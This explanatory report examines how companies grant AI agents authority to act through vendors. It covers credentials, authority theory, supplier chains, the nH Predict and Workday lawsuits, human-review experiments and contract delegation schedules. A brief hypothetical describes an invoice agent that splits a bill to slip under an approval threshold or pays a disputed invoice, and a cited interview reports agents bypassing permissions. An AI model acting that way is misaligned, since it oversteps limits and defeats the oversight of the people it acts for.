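# How organisations give AI agents authority to act through vendors, and how the risks differ from tools that only advise

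## What it means to let a purchased AI system act

An AI agent uses an AI model to plan steps towards a goal and carries them out through connected software. Companies have long bought software that acts, such as payroll programs that pay salaries, but those programs follow rules written in advance. An agent can work out some of the steps itself from an instruction in ordinary language. The company using an agent has often bought it from another firm, which may have built it on a model trained by a third, so several organisations shape what the agent does in the buyer's name.

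A supplier bills a company £4,800 for repairs. The company's AI tool reads the invoice, compares it with the purchase order and shows a clerk the line "matches order, recommend payment". The clerk looks it over and approves the payment, and the bank sends the money. If the tool misread the amount, or a fraudster forged the invoice, the clerk has a chance to notice before the money leaves the account.

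A year later the company replaces the tool with an agent. The agent reads the same kind of invoice, makes the same comparison and sends the instruction to the bank. The clerk finds the payment in a log the next morning. Both products could run on the same model and misread the same share of invoices, but an error that the tool would only have shown on a screen can now send money to the wrong account.

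A tool that recommends a payment is an advisory tool, meaning its output takes effect only if a person acts on it. An agent that makes the payment has operational authority, which is the permission and technical ability to act in an organisation's name or in its systems without a person approving each action.

### Permission, credentials and habit

An agent's operational authority has three layers: what the contract permits it to do, what its credentials enable it to do, and which of its actions staff leave unreviewed in practice. These layers can differ widely for a single agent.

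Suppose the contract lets the invoice agent pay bills of up to £5,000 that match an order. This limit belongs in the delegation schedule, the part of the contract that lists what the agent may and may not do. To pay bills, the agent needs access to the accounting system and the bank, usually through an access token, a digital credential that lets software use a system without a person logging in. Whoever set up the token copied the clerk's permissions, so the agent, like the clerk, can pay up to £20,000 and change suppliers' bank details. Company policy tells the clerk to read the log every morning, but by the third month she reads it only on Fridays.

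The contract allows this agent to pay up to £5,000, but the bank will let it pay up to £20,000, and nobody monitors it for most of the week. The contract will matter a good deal when the two companies argue over who bears a loss, but the token needs its own limit to block a £12,000 transfer.

Matching an agent's credentials to the contract is difficult. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that run agents for real users for *Measuring Agents in Production*. One team had given its agent the same role-based permissions as the person using it, but reported that agents could still bypass those settings when tools or documents had conflicting permissions.

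Some evidence from programmers suggests that habit can also widen an agent's authority. Claude Code, a coding agent sold by the model developer Anthropic, asks for manual approval by default. According to a second-hand summary of Anthropic's usage data on jc-aiwiki, use of automatic approval rises from about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with 750 or more. Some of that increase may reflect well-earned trust, but either way the agent gained authority without any change to a contract.

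In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction for supply-chain software between authority, which determines which decisions an agent may make, and autonomy, which is how independently it makes them in practice. They also point out that companies hand over authority well before a system executes anything, for instance when they let it interpret and rank incoming information. A program that only sorts invoices into "routine" and "needs review" never pays anyone, but it determines which invoices the clerk will read.

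### Who really decides

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A subordinate can have real authority without formal authority. His superior can always overrule him, but if she knows much less than he does and their aims are close enough, she does better to accept his proposal than to guess at an alternative.

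Their model makes the reasoning exact. A superior and a subordinate each look into a set of possible projects. With probability E the superior learns what every project is worth; with probability e the subordinate does. B is the profit from the superior's favourite project, and α, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of B she can expect when the subordinate's favourite goes ahead instead. Finding things out costs her g(E). Her expected payoff is

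E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

The middle term covers the cases in which the agent is informed and the principal is not, so she approves what he proposes. This happens with probability (1 − E)·e, where E is the probability that the principal is informed and e is the probability that the agent is. If a clerk properly examines one invoice in ten and the software reads nine in ten correctly, the software's proposal decides the outcome in 81% of cases, regardless of who signs.

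Differentiating the payoff shows that the superior checks until the effort of a little more checking equals its benefit, (1 − α·e)·B. With a mediocre subordinate, say α and e both at 0.5, that benefit is 75% of B. With a good one, α at 0.95 and e at 0.9, it is 14.5%. Checking loses about four-fifths of its value as the proposals improve, so a clerk who stops reading may be responding sensibly to a tool that is usually right, but the rare bad proposal then goes through as well. Aghion and Tirole list other conditions that discourage checking, including overload and urgency. A supervisor with too many matters to handle endorses poor projects involuntarily, and company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved can usually do little but approve it.

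In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) accept that people who review AI recommendations may slide into rubber-stamping, and hold that regulated firms must counter this with the usual remedy of staff training and organisational processes. Under the 1997 model, training alone should do little, because it leaves the clerk's incentives unchanged. Making each check easier, for example by showing the invoice and the order side by side, or giving the clerk fewer invoices would change those incentives.

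The model fits software imperfectly. In it, subordinates may prefer a different project from their superior because they have careers and comforts of their own. When an invoice agent proposes something the company would not want, the mismatch comes from training data, design choices and the vendor's settings. The fit is worse once the system acts. In the model, a superior can use formal authority before the project starts. A company whose agent has already paid an invoice keeps the right to decide about invoices in general, but it can only ask for that money back.

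### Setting the goal and choosing the means

Reed and colleagues also distinguish agents from older automation by two kinds of autonomy. The human user keeps goal autonomy, the power to set the aim, while the agent gets solution autonomy, the power to choose how to reach it. The agent can also revise its method as it works, call on other AI systems and make payments directly.

Suppose the finance manager tells the agent to clear overdue invoices by the end of the month and avoid late fees. The agent could pursue that aim by paying an invoice that the company is disputing, or by splitting a £9,000 bill into two payments, each below the approval threshold, the amount at which it must ask a person. The manager chose neither method and would have forbidden both if she had thought of them.

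Companies have always answered for employees, who also choose their own methods, but Reed and colleagues think agents are not comparable because they are less predictable. An agent imitates causal reasoning and may mistake a correlation for a cause. Its tolerance for risk may be very different from its user's, and the user will struggle to detect or correct this. When asked to explain a decision, it gives a plausible account that may not reflect how it made the decision.

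These reasons for caution apply to agents with wide discretion, and many agents now in use have much less. In 16 of the 20 cases that Pan and colleagues studied, the builders had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One insurance agent looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It completes each task by itself but cannot change the order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox (a sealed test environment) with automated checks on the results. Solution autonomy comes in degrees, and whoever configures the agent can limit it.

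### The chain from developer to outsider

Reed and colleagues follow an AI system along a chain of organisations, each of which sees part of it. The table shows how the links would apply to the invoice agent.

| Link | Knows | Tends not to know | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer, which trains the underlying model | The model's limitations and known ways of failing | How buyers will use it | Training, and the limits on behaviour that training instils |
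| Agent vendor, which builds a product on the model and sells or runs it | How it adapted the model and connected it to other software | Faults the developer kept confidential or never found; each customer's exceptions | Product design, default settings, updates |
| Customer organisation, which puts the agent to work | Its own business, and what an error would cost | Failures already known further up the chain | Goals, permissions, workflow, staff review |
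| Outsider, anyone the agent's actions affect who is not party to the contract | What the action did to them | Often, that an agent was involved and who supplied it | Nothing in how the agent works |

One company can occupy two links in the chain, as Anthropic does when it sells Claude Code. The chain can also include several vendors in a row, each adding a layer.

The EU's AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, names two of these roles. The "provider" is the developer of an AI system, and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses it, here the customer organisation. The provider of a finished invoice agent will often be the agent vendor, which developed the system even if it did not train the model. Reed and colleagues find the Act's vocabulary unhelpful because it has no separate name for firms that adapt a model for a narrower use. They reserve "deployer" for those firms, so a buyer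 reading both texts has to check which meaning applies.

Reed and colleagues give three reasons why information about risks does not reach firms further down the supply chain: firms keep it confidential, they do not know that they have created a risk, or the risk arises only when components are combined. For example, a model that reads 04/05 as 5 April may work well in testing, and so may an accounting system that reads it as 4 May. When the two are connected, they pay bills on the wrong day, and neither supplier would have found the fault alone.

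Control over a purchased AI system is also uneven. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, describes "stacked delegation", in which an organisation delegates judgement to an AI system whose limits an outside vendor has already set. The vendor fixes the model's general dispositions in training, the organisation writes the prompts and workflows, and individual users phrase their requests. The organisation and its users can change the system's behaviour within the vendor's limits but cannot widen those limits.

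To test this, Park gave 20 business decisions, each with two options, to commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and to one of Meta's Llama models before and after alignment, the training that instils a developer's chosen values. Alignment made the Llama model substantially less able to switch its recommendation when the context justified it, and the commercial models were about as rigid or more so. In a separate ranking task, alignment also changed which stakeholders the system favoured. The evidence on the commercial models is indirect because nobody outside those companies can run the unaligned versions, and Park measured recommendations in scenarios, not actions in a live business. The results still weaken the assumption that a buyer can fix any mismatch with better instructions. Some of that rigidity is desirable because the training that makes a model hard to redirect is also meant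 to stop it endorsing something dangerous.

### Five ways in

Authority reaches an agent by at least five routes. Companies divide up approvals differently, so what follows describes common arrangements and not rules.

Organisations inspect AI agents most closely when they buy them as finished products. A department head finds the product and the money, procurement negotiates, lawyers read the contract and the security team sends a questionnaire. Most of these checks were developed for software that stores information. They cover where the data is stored and who can read it, but may not cover what the product can do to the company's systems or how anyone would undo it.

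A company can also build its own agent on a vendor's platform. The head of IT or engineering approves the platform once, and later agents need no new purchase and so get no new review. The people who build the agent also choose its permissions and test whether they work. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. That figure covers software of every kind, but each such decision also removes a purchase that procurement would have asked questions about. Governance is rarely builders' main concern. When Pan and colleagues asked them for their greatest challenge, 38% of the 29 who answered named core technical performance and 3% named transparency and governance,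 the category that includes accountability.

Companies sometimes give an AI agent authority to act without buying anything new. For example, the vendor of an accounting package adds an agent to software the company already licenses, and an administrator switches it on. The company originally reviewed a product that displayed invoices, but the agent can also pay them, using access the package has had for years. No one repeats the review because there is no new supplier and perhaps no extra charge.

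An employee can grant similar authority on her own. She signs up for an AI assistant, connects it to her work email and calendar, and clicks "allow" on a consent screen that lists what the assistant may read and change. She can give it whatever access her job gives her. Unless IT restricts or reviews such connections, nobody else checks her decision, and the company may not learn of it. The company may also have no contract with the assistant's vendor.

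The last route is through an outsourcer. The finance director hires a firm to process invoices and signs a contract covering speed, accuracy and price. If the firm later gives the work to agents, the contract may not require it to tell the company. The agents then use logins that the company issued for the firm's staff, and by approving the service, the finance director has in effect approved agents without assessing them. The question to ask before signing is who or what will do the work.

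### How many agents, and how far they run

McKinsey's survey ran from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries, which Tinkoff and colleagues weighted by each country's share of world GDP. They defined agents as "AI systems based on foundation models that act in the real world" and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. At organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% of respondents said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

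The numbers are much lower within any one function. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade-press account of the survey, reports 12% for IT, 11% for knowledge management, 10% for software engineering and 3% for manufacturing. Respondents were describing their own employers, and a company can be "scaling" agents whether or not a person approves what they do. For example, a company whose agents draft every payment but send none could truthfully answer yes.

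Pan and colleagues come closer to answering that question. Besides their 20 interviews, they collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents, and focused on the 86 who described a system in production or in a pilot with users. The study ran from April to November 2025. Of the 60 who answered the question about steps, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes (elsewhere the paper says "fewer than ten"), and 47% said fewer than five. Just over half of the systems mainly serve the organisation's own employees, which makes mistakes easier to catch, and 40% serve outside customers.

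The builders interviewed restrict their agents in several ways. Six teams give agents read-only access, so an agent that diagnoses a fault in a live system writes a report and an engineer makes the repair. Three confine agents to sandboxes or simulations. One places its own software between the agent and the production systems, so the agent can use only the functions the team has exposed. Some of these systems plan and investigate with little help but, by the definition above, are still advisory tools when it comes to making changes.

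The sample leans towards careful builders. Pan and colleagues recruited through Berkeley events, an online course, a practitioners' meetup and their own professional networks, and the teams they interviewed were mostly in the Americas. The researchers ask readers to treat the results as qualitative evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates of prevalence. A survey of people who build agents is unlikely to capture agents that an administrator recently switched on or that an employee connected without telling anyone. The data are also about a year old, and large companies' use of agents rose quickly over that year.

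Usage records avoid some of these problems but have others. Anthropic analysed how customers use its models through its public API, which lets other companies' software call them. It could see individual tool calls, which are single requests by an agent to use a piece of software, but could not link them into longer sequences. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code because it is the company's own product. The jc-aiwiki summary puts the median turn there at about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

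The number of steps or minutes an agent runs without human intervention doesn't measure what it can do in that time. The invoice agent needs perhaps four steps to read the bill, find the order, compare the two and pay. It would be among the 47% of systems in Pan and colleagues' survey that take the fewest steps before a person intervenes, yet it would have paid the bill before the clerk opened the log.

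## Tools that only advise: hiring and insurance software

Insurers in the United States use a program called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Employers use recruiting software from Workday to score and rank job applicants. The companies behind both products say the tools are advisory and that people make the decisions. Patients' families and rejected applicants have sued, alleging that the software often decided. Neither case has gone to trial, so most claims about how staff used the products remain unproven.

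### Estimating how long a patient needs care

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over. More than half of those eligible belong to a Medicare Advantage plan, which a private insurer runs for a set payment per member. The insurer therefore saves money when a member uses less or cheaper care. Skilled nursing facilities, for example, provide short-term nursing and rehabilitation. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), the average stay in one cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 in 2022, while thirty days of visits at home cost about $1,907. Private insurers negotiate their own rates, but the gap is large enough to give them a financial reason to prefer home care.

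naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, manages this kind of care for the group's own insurance arm, UnitedHealthcare, and for rival insurers such as Humana. Its nH Predict software compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and outputs the number of days of care that the person should need, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, from a newsletter critical of the insurance industry. The software comes in early. In a sample case from a January 2022 presentation that the Senate subcommittee obtained, a naviHealth care coordinator completes nH Predict while the patient is still in hospital, to determine the best place for the next stage of care.

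The estimate describes patients in general, but the insurer has a duty to each individual patient. Under federal rules for 2024, a Medicare Advantage insurer may refuse to cover this care in a given setting only if the patient does not meet traditional Medicare's criteria for that setting. A patient can recover more slowly than similar patients did and still meet the criteria. Past lengths of stay may also reflect what insurers were willing to pay for. If so, the software would repeat earlier cuts by treating the shortened stays as a measure of medical need.

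The lead plaintiff against UnitedHealth is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who fractured his leg and ankle in spring 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, allegedly because the algorithm had determined that he was done with rehabilitation. His family disagreed and paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Payerchin reported in November 2023 that the class action could involve thousands of people in 21 states (*UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*).

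naviHealth set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days that nH Predict projected, according to internal documents that HEALTH CARE un-covered describes. Employees who missed the target allegedly risked discipline, whatever the patient's doctor thought. One per cent of a 20-day estimate is less than five hours. If naviHealth applied the target to an employee's average, she could give one patient three extra days only by taking about three days from others. An employee with such a target has a strong reason to agree with the software, so her agreement is weak evidence that the estimate was right.

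UnitedHealth rejects the families' account. Since they sued, it has said publicly that nH Predict is a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan. Parts of both accounts could be true, because a company can require an employee to make every decision and also penalise her for departing from the software's estimate.

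### What the denial figures can support

The "90% error rate" often quoted for nH Predict comes from the complaint and is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. According to the complaint, about 0.2% of patients appealed. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and an appeal may include records that the first reviewer lacked, so the reversal rate is a poor measure of how often the software's estimates are wrong.

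The federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) has firmer numbers in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, although they cover admission to nursing facilities, not length of stay, and do not isolate the effect of nH Predict. The office examined requests to 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers denied 12%. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. For every 1,000 requests, that makes 120 denials, of which about 98 were not appealed and about 20 were reversed on appeal.

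naviHealth processed half of all the requests. It denied 14% of them, against 11% where insurers did the work themselves and 9% at other contractors, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed denials, as Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* notes. Reversal rates this high suggest that the first review was often poor. Over-reliance on software could explain that, but so could missing records or weak training, and HHS OIG raised training and oversight as its concern about contractors. Whatever the cause, insurers had handed this contractor the first human review as well as buying its estimates.

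UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, while its overall denial rate rose from 7.3% to 7.6%. The company was introducing several kinds of automation at the time. In early 2021 it tested one of them, a model separate from nH Predict that sorted requests into automatic approvals and cases for staff. Committee minutes recorded faster handling and more denials, and attributed the extra denials to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. That may be right, since software can correct lax reviewers, but it can also mislead careful ones, and we can't tell from a denial rate which happened. The subcommittee's majority staff, who wrote the report, called the data troubling whether software or human discretion was responsible.

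In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim let the families' breach-of-contract claims go forward. The claims concern UnitedHealth's promises to members about how it would make coverage decisions, so the role of the human reviewers is central. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over information on how naviHealth built nH Predict and whether it was meant to replace doctors. Over the summer the case moved towards a decision on whether the families can sue on behalf of a class. No court has found that nH Predict decided anyone's coverage.

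### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley and four other applicants over 40 allege that they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and that employers rejected them almost every time without an interview. Mobley claims that Workday's AI-based recommendation system discriminates by race, age and disability, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). He sued Workday, the software vendor, although it was not offering any of these jobs.

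US discrimination statutes treat an employer's agents as employers, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be such an agent. The plaintiff, Mobley, alleged that employers had delegated to Workday the traditional hiring task of rejecting some applicants at the screening stage and advancing others. Lin distinguished Workday's software, which allegedly took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, from software that mechanically applies an employer's criteria. She also reasoned that an employer should not be able to escape discrimination law by handing the work to someone else, whether a person or a program then does it.

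This ruling came on a motion to dismiss, in which the defendant argues that the plaintiff has no legal claim even if everything in the complaint is true. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, calls such a motion a legal "So what?" Judge Lin therefore decided that a vendor can be an agent on facts like those alleged, but she did not decide whether Workday was one. She dismissed the intentional discrimination claims and let the disparate impact claims proceed. Disparate impact means that a practice harms a protected group disproportionately, even if nobody intended it.

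Workday calls the claims false and says its "AI recruiting tools don't make hiring decisions," according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. Workday also says that customers keep full control of hiring, that the software considers only job qualifications, and that it tests its products for harm to protected groups. A spokesman said some customers do not use the AI features.

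Control over hiring is harder to assess when nobody opens most of the applications. Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications, the software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 50. She chooses freely among those 50, but the ranking has already ruled out the other 950 applicants, even though the software rejected nobody. A low rank from an advisory tool can therefore take effect without anyone acting on it. Park argues more generally that a system which proposes the options can acquire real authority while managers keep formal sign-off.

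In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over 40 and invite them to join a collective action over alleged age discrimination. According to Akin Gump's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim*, the court preliminarily found that the applicants had enough in common because Mobley had alleged a single policy, the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) believed this was the country's first preliminary certification for alleged age discrimination by AI in hiring. Labor and Employment Law Insights reports that Workday had told the court that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system in the relevant period. The figure does not show how many of those rejections followed an AI recommendation.

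Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists several rulings that followed in 2026. In June a judge let the applicants' claims under California law stand, and in July Workday failed to get an early appeal against a ruling that lets job applicants bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law. Workday also won a ruling that attorney-client privilege protects its bias-testing data. The company relies on that testing in its public defence, but the applicants cannot examine the results and must build their own statistics.

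*Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs presented those statistics in September, when they asked the court to certify a class covering age, sex, disability and race. Their experts claim that rejection rates differed from the expected rates by more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and more than 15 for women, according to lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Standard deviations measure how unlikely a gap is to arise by chance, not how large it is. With 2.4 million applicants in each of two groups and a rejection rate near 90%, a gap of half a percentage point would exceed 18 standard deviations. The size of the gap, and whether differences in qualifications explain it, matter more than the number of standard deviations.

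The applicants also argue that many rejections came quickly and in the evening, overnight or at weekends, which suggests that no person reviewed them. The timing and speed do suggest some kind of automation, but an employer's own rule, such as rejecting anyone without a required licence, could produce the same pattern without an AI score.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court not to let the applicants proceed as a group, arguing that they cannot show that the tools affected them all in the same way (Hoff, 2026, *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*). The objection has some force, because one employer may read every application while another reads only those at the top of the list. Workday's customers therefore also determine how far its software merely advises. No court has decided whether the tools discriminated.

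### How often reviewers catch a wrong recommendation

UnitedHealth and Workday both rely on having a person who can overrule the software. Researchers have tested how well people do this by deliberately giving them wrong advice.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors among the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of ratings that were wrong by two points, 41% of those wrong by three and 55% of those wrong by four, the largest errors. The experts had also given their own ratings, which they rarely revised.

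*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did worse. The 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
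|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still got more than half of these cases wrong. The researchers invented the suggestions and made almost a third of the later ones wrong, so the results do not predict error rates in a hospital using a real product.

People followed wrong advice much less often in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) than in the mammogram study. The 2026 paper compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Participants made an identification before they saw an AI system's advice, as the experts in *EduPanel* apparently did, and could then change their answer. One group switched to a wrong recommendation 9.0% of the time and the other 3.9%. Forming a view first may protect reviewers from wrong advice,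 but the tasks and people differed too much from those in the mammogram study to prove it.

*BiasLab* (2026) summarises a hiring experiment in which people chose candidates with help from a racially biased AI system. They selected the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, but chose equally across racial groups without AI advice. In a case like Mobley's, a recruiter who follows the ranking this closely would give applicants very little protection against any bias in it.

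But human review can work well. In a randomised trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists used a medical AI model called AMIE and reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses. That figure excludes any fabrications they missed. Even so, they usually identified the fabrications, and cardiologists working with the model made fewer errors overall. They were qualified people assessing cases in their own field, which is closer to good professional review than to a quick look at a score.

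### Effort and information

Reviewers also check less when they believe the system is reliable. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with AI-drafted briefs, 30% of which contained an error. When reviewers were given the true error rate, all 40 reviews included at least one lookup to check the draft, and no wrong figures reached the client. When they were given a false rate of 3%, 29 of 40 reviews included no lookups, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. The difference came entirely from the reviewers' effort. This was a small, controlled test with planted errors, so it is better evidence for the logic of Aghion and Tirole's model than for what staff in a particular office would do.

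A vendor's accuracy claim can weaken the review meant to catch the tool's mistakes. *Counting the Bandages* recommends that a company skip review for a kind of task only after about 3/q audits of that task have found no errors, where q is the highest error rate the company would accept without review. If the true error rate were q, the chance of n clean audits in a row would be (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when n reaches 3/q. A company willing to accept one error in 100 would need about 300 clean audits.

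Some errors are also easier to see than others. Reviewers in the same test caught 89% of errors in which the draft used another company's figure, because that figure then appeared twice in the text, and 44% to 67% of the other kinds. A care coordinator who sees only "17 days" has no such clue and must check the patient's records to discover that the estimate is wrong.

Software can make human review easier. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examined how people reviewed debt cases in which one side had not responded and the court could rule without hearing from them. An AI assistant pointed reviewers to the relevant passages for each legal requirement. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and review time fell by more than 25%. Reviewers made 62% fewer errors on one requirement, the balance of the debt.

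Explanations help reviewers less reliably than citations do. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations of an AI system's output do not consistently reduce over-reliance and can increase trust in wrong advice. A reviewer can check a citation against the document it points to, but a fluent explanation may give her nothing to check, and she may accept it because it sounds reasonable.

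### Scoring a supplier and approving one

Before the repair company in the earlier example could send its invoice, someone had to approve the company as a supplier. Software could help by combining sanctions lists, financial accounts and delivery records into a risk score. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) use scoring and approval to distinguish two things a company might try to buy: an output it can check, and responsibility for how it uses that output.

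A buyer can verify a score by comparing it with the inputs, and the vendor can back it with a service commitment. Approval takes more judgement to verify, and responsibility for it stays with named people and committees inside the company, who follow its contract policy and record exceptions. Hydari and Muzaffar draw a parallel with law, where a lawyer remains responsible for a brief even if someone has verified every citation in it.

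Suppose the repair company scores 82 out of 100, which counts as low risk, and a clerk correctly confirms that the score follows from the data. She has not considered whether her employer should depend on a single repair company, or whether this one belongs to the finance manager's brother. Someone has to weigh those facts and answer for the result. If the form has one box marked "reviewed", nobody can tell later whether the clerk checked the arithmetic or approved the supplier.

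The same gap exists in the two lawsuits. An estimate of 17 days may be a sound average for similar patients, but to end payment on day 17, the insurer must find that this patient no longer qualifies for care. Similarly, an employer has to justify rejecting the people at the bottom of a ranking, even if the ranking follows correctly from the data.

Hydari and Muzaffar use the supplier case to illustrate their theory, not to test it. They expect vendors to sell scoring, while the organisation that must defend the decision keeps the power to approve it. That division depends on the organisation reviewing the scores before it approves anything. If employers accept a vendor's ranking without review, the vendor comes close to making the decision, and a court might treat it that way under Judge Lin's reasoning about agents.

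### What a reviewer adds

A reviewer can stop a wrong recommendation before it affects anyone, which matters most when the harm is hard to undo. A patient who wins an appeal may already have gone without care or paid for it, and most patients in the federal figures never appealed.

A human reviewer can use facts that the software lacks, such as the stairs in a patient's house or the reason for a gap in a CV. Reviewers also differ from one another, which matters when many employers use the same ranking software. If the software misjudges an applicant, all of those employers may reject them. Separate recruiters who read the application are less likely to all make the same mistake, unless they all follow the ranking.

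Reviewers need time to do any of this. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that in 2021 UnitedHealthcare approved a system that cut the average review by six to ten minutes, while still requiring a doctor or nurse to verify the main evidence. This may be harmless if the system only speeds up the search for documents, but cutting the time spent reading them would do harm. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, plaintiffs in a separate lawsuit allege that a system at the insurer Cigna let doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second, which would be too fast to examine a patient's records.

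They also need the underlying records and an honest account of how often the system is wrong. It would be sensible for them to write down their own estimate before seeing the software's. This costs more than confirming a recommendation, so a company might do it for every refusal of care and only a sample of approvals.

Freedom to disagree is harder to protect, because good reviewers will often be wrong when they object. Suppose a system is wrong in 5% of cases and its reviewers perform like the experts in *EduPanel*. In 1,000 cases, they would catch 22 of the 50 errors and wrongly object to 95 correct outputs. More than four in five of their objections would be mistaken, and a manager who looked only at that record might tell them to object less. But if a mistaken objection wastes ten minutes and a missed error sends a patient home too early, the 22 catches could easily justify the 95 mistaken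 objections. A target for agreement with the software, like the one naviHealth allegedly set, would penalise reviewers for correct and mistaken objections alike.

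## Writing the authority into a contract

A manufacturer gets about 250 emails a week from suppliers asking when it will pay them. Many of the payments are delayed because of a mistake on the invoice, such as a missing order number or the wrong tax rate. The company buys an agent that answers the emails and corrects the invoices. Its contract with the vendor has to settle what the agent may do alone and who bears the loss when the agent makes a mistake.

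Vendors usually offer a software-as-a-service (SaaS) subscription, in which the vendor runs a program on its own servers and the customer pays to use it. The vendor is responsible for keeping the program available, and the customer is responsible for what its staff do with it. This division suits a spreadsheet, because the vendor cannot know whether a formula is right for the customer's business. It also suits an AI tool that drafts replies for a clerk, who can correct them before sending.

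Mayer Brown's *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) argues that a standard subscription fits badly when the agent sends the reply itself. The customer is still responsible for the agent's actions under that contract, even though the vendor designed the agent for this job and the customer may have little power to change how it works.

Mayer Brown suggests borrowing from business process outsourcing, in which a company hires another firm to do a job such as running its accounts office. Under an outsourcing contract, the customer pays for work done to an agreed standard, limits what the outsourcer's staff may agree to on its behalf, and can inspect their work. Mayer Brown applies these ideas to six clauses of an agent contract and expects the result to be a hybrid that keeps the subscription and adds commitments about the work.

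How well an outsourcing contract fits depends on who controls the agent. A company that builds its own agents on a general-purpose platform makes most of the choices that an outsourcer would make, so a subscription may still suit it. Unlike ten human clerks, who will make different mistakes, an agent that misreads one supplier's invoice layout may misread every invoice with that layout. A contract for an agent therefore needs limits on the total damage as well as on each action.

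### A delegation schedule for the invoice agent

The first of the six clauses defines the service. In a standard subscription, the service is a hosted platform and a right to use it, so an agent's mistaken email to a supplier counts as the customer's use of the platform. Mayer Brown would define the service as the tasks the vendor agrees to complete using agents. The contract would also contain a delegation schedule, including the points at which the agents must stop and ask a person. In one of the firm's examples, an agent may offer a customer a service visit but not a refund.

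For the invoice agent, a short delegation schedule could look like this:

| Area | May do alone | Must get approval first | May never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier queries | Confirm receipt, status and due date, writing only to an address on the supplier's record | Reply to a supplier who disputes an amount or mentions legal action | Admit that the company owes money, or agree to late fees |
| Invoice corrections | Correct order numbers, dates and tax, changing totals by up to £100 per invoice and £1,000 a day overall | Make larger changes: the accounts clerk approves up to £1,000 per invoice and the finance manager anything above that | Split a correction to stay under a limit |
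| Supplier records | Read them | Update a contact name or phone number | Change bank details |
| Payments | Look up a payment date | Put a payment on hold | Send, bring forward or redirect a payment |

The schedule also needs a rule for unanswered approval requests. If nobody responds within two working days, the invoice stays unchanged and the agent reminds the finance manager. Without that rule, the two companies could later disagree about whether silence meant consent.

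The daily limit deals with repeated errors. Suppose the agent applies the wrong tax rate and adds £90 to each of 300 invoices. Every correction is below the £100 limit, but together they come to £27,000. A daily limit of £1,000 would stop the agent after 11 invoices.

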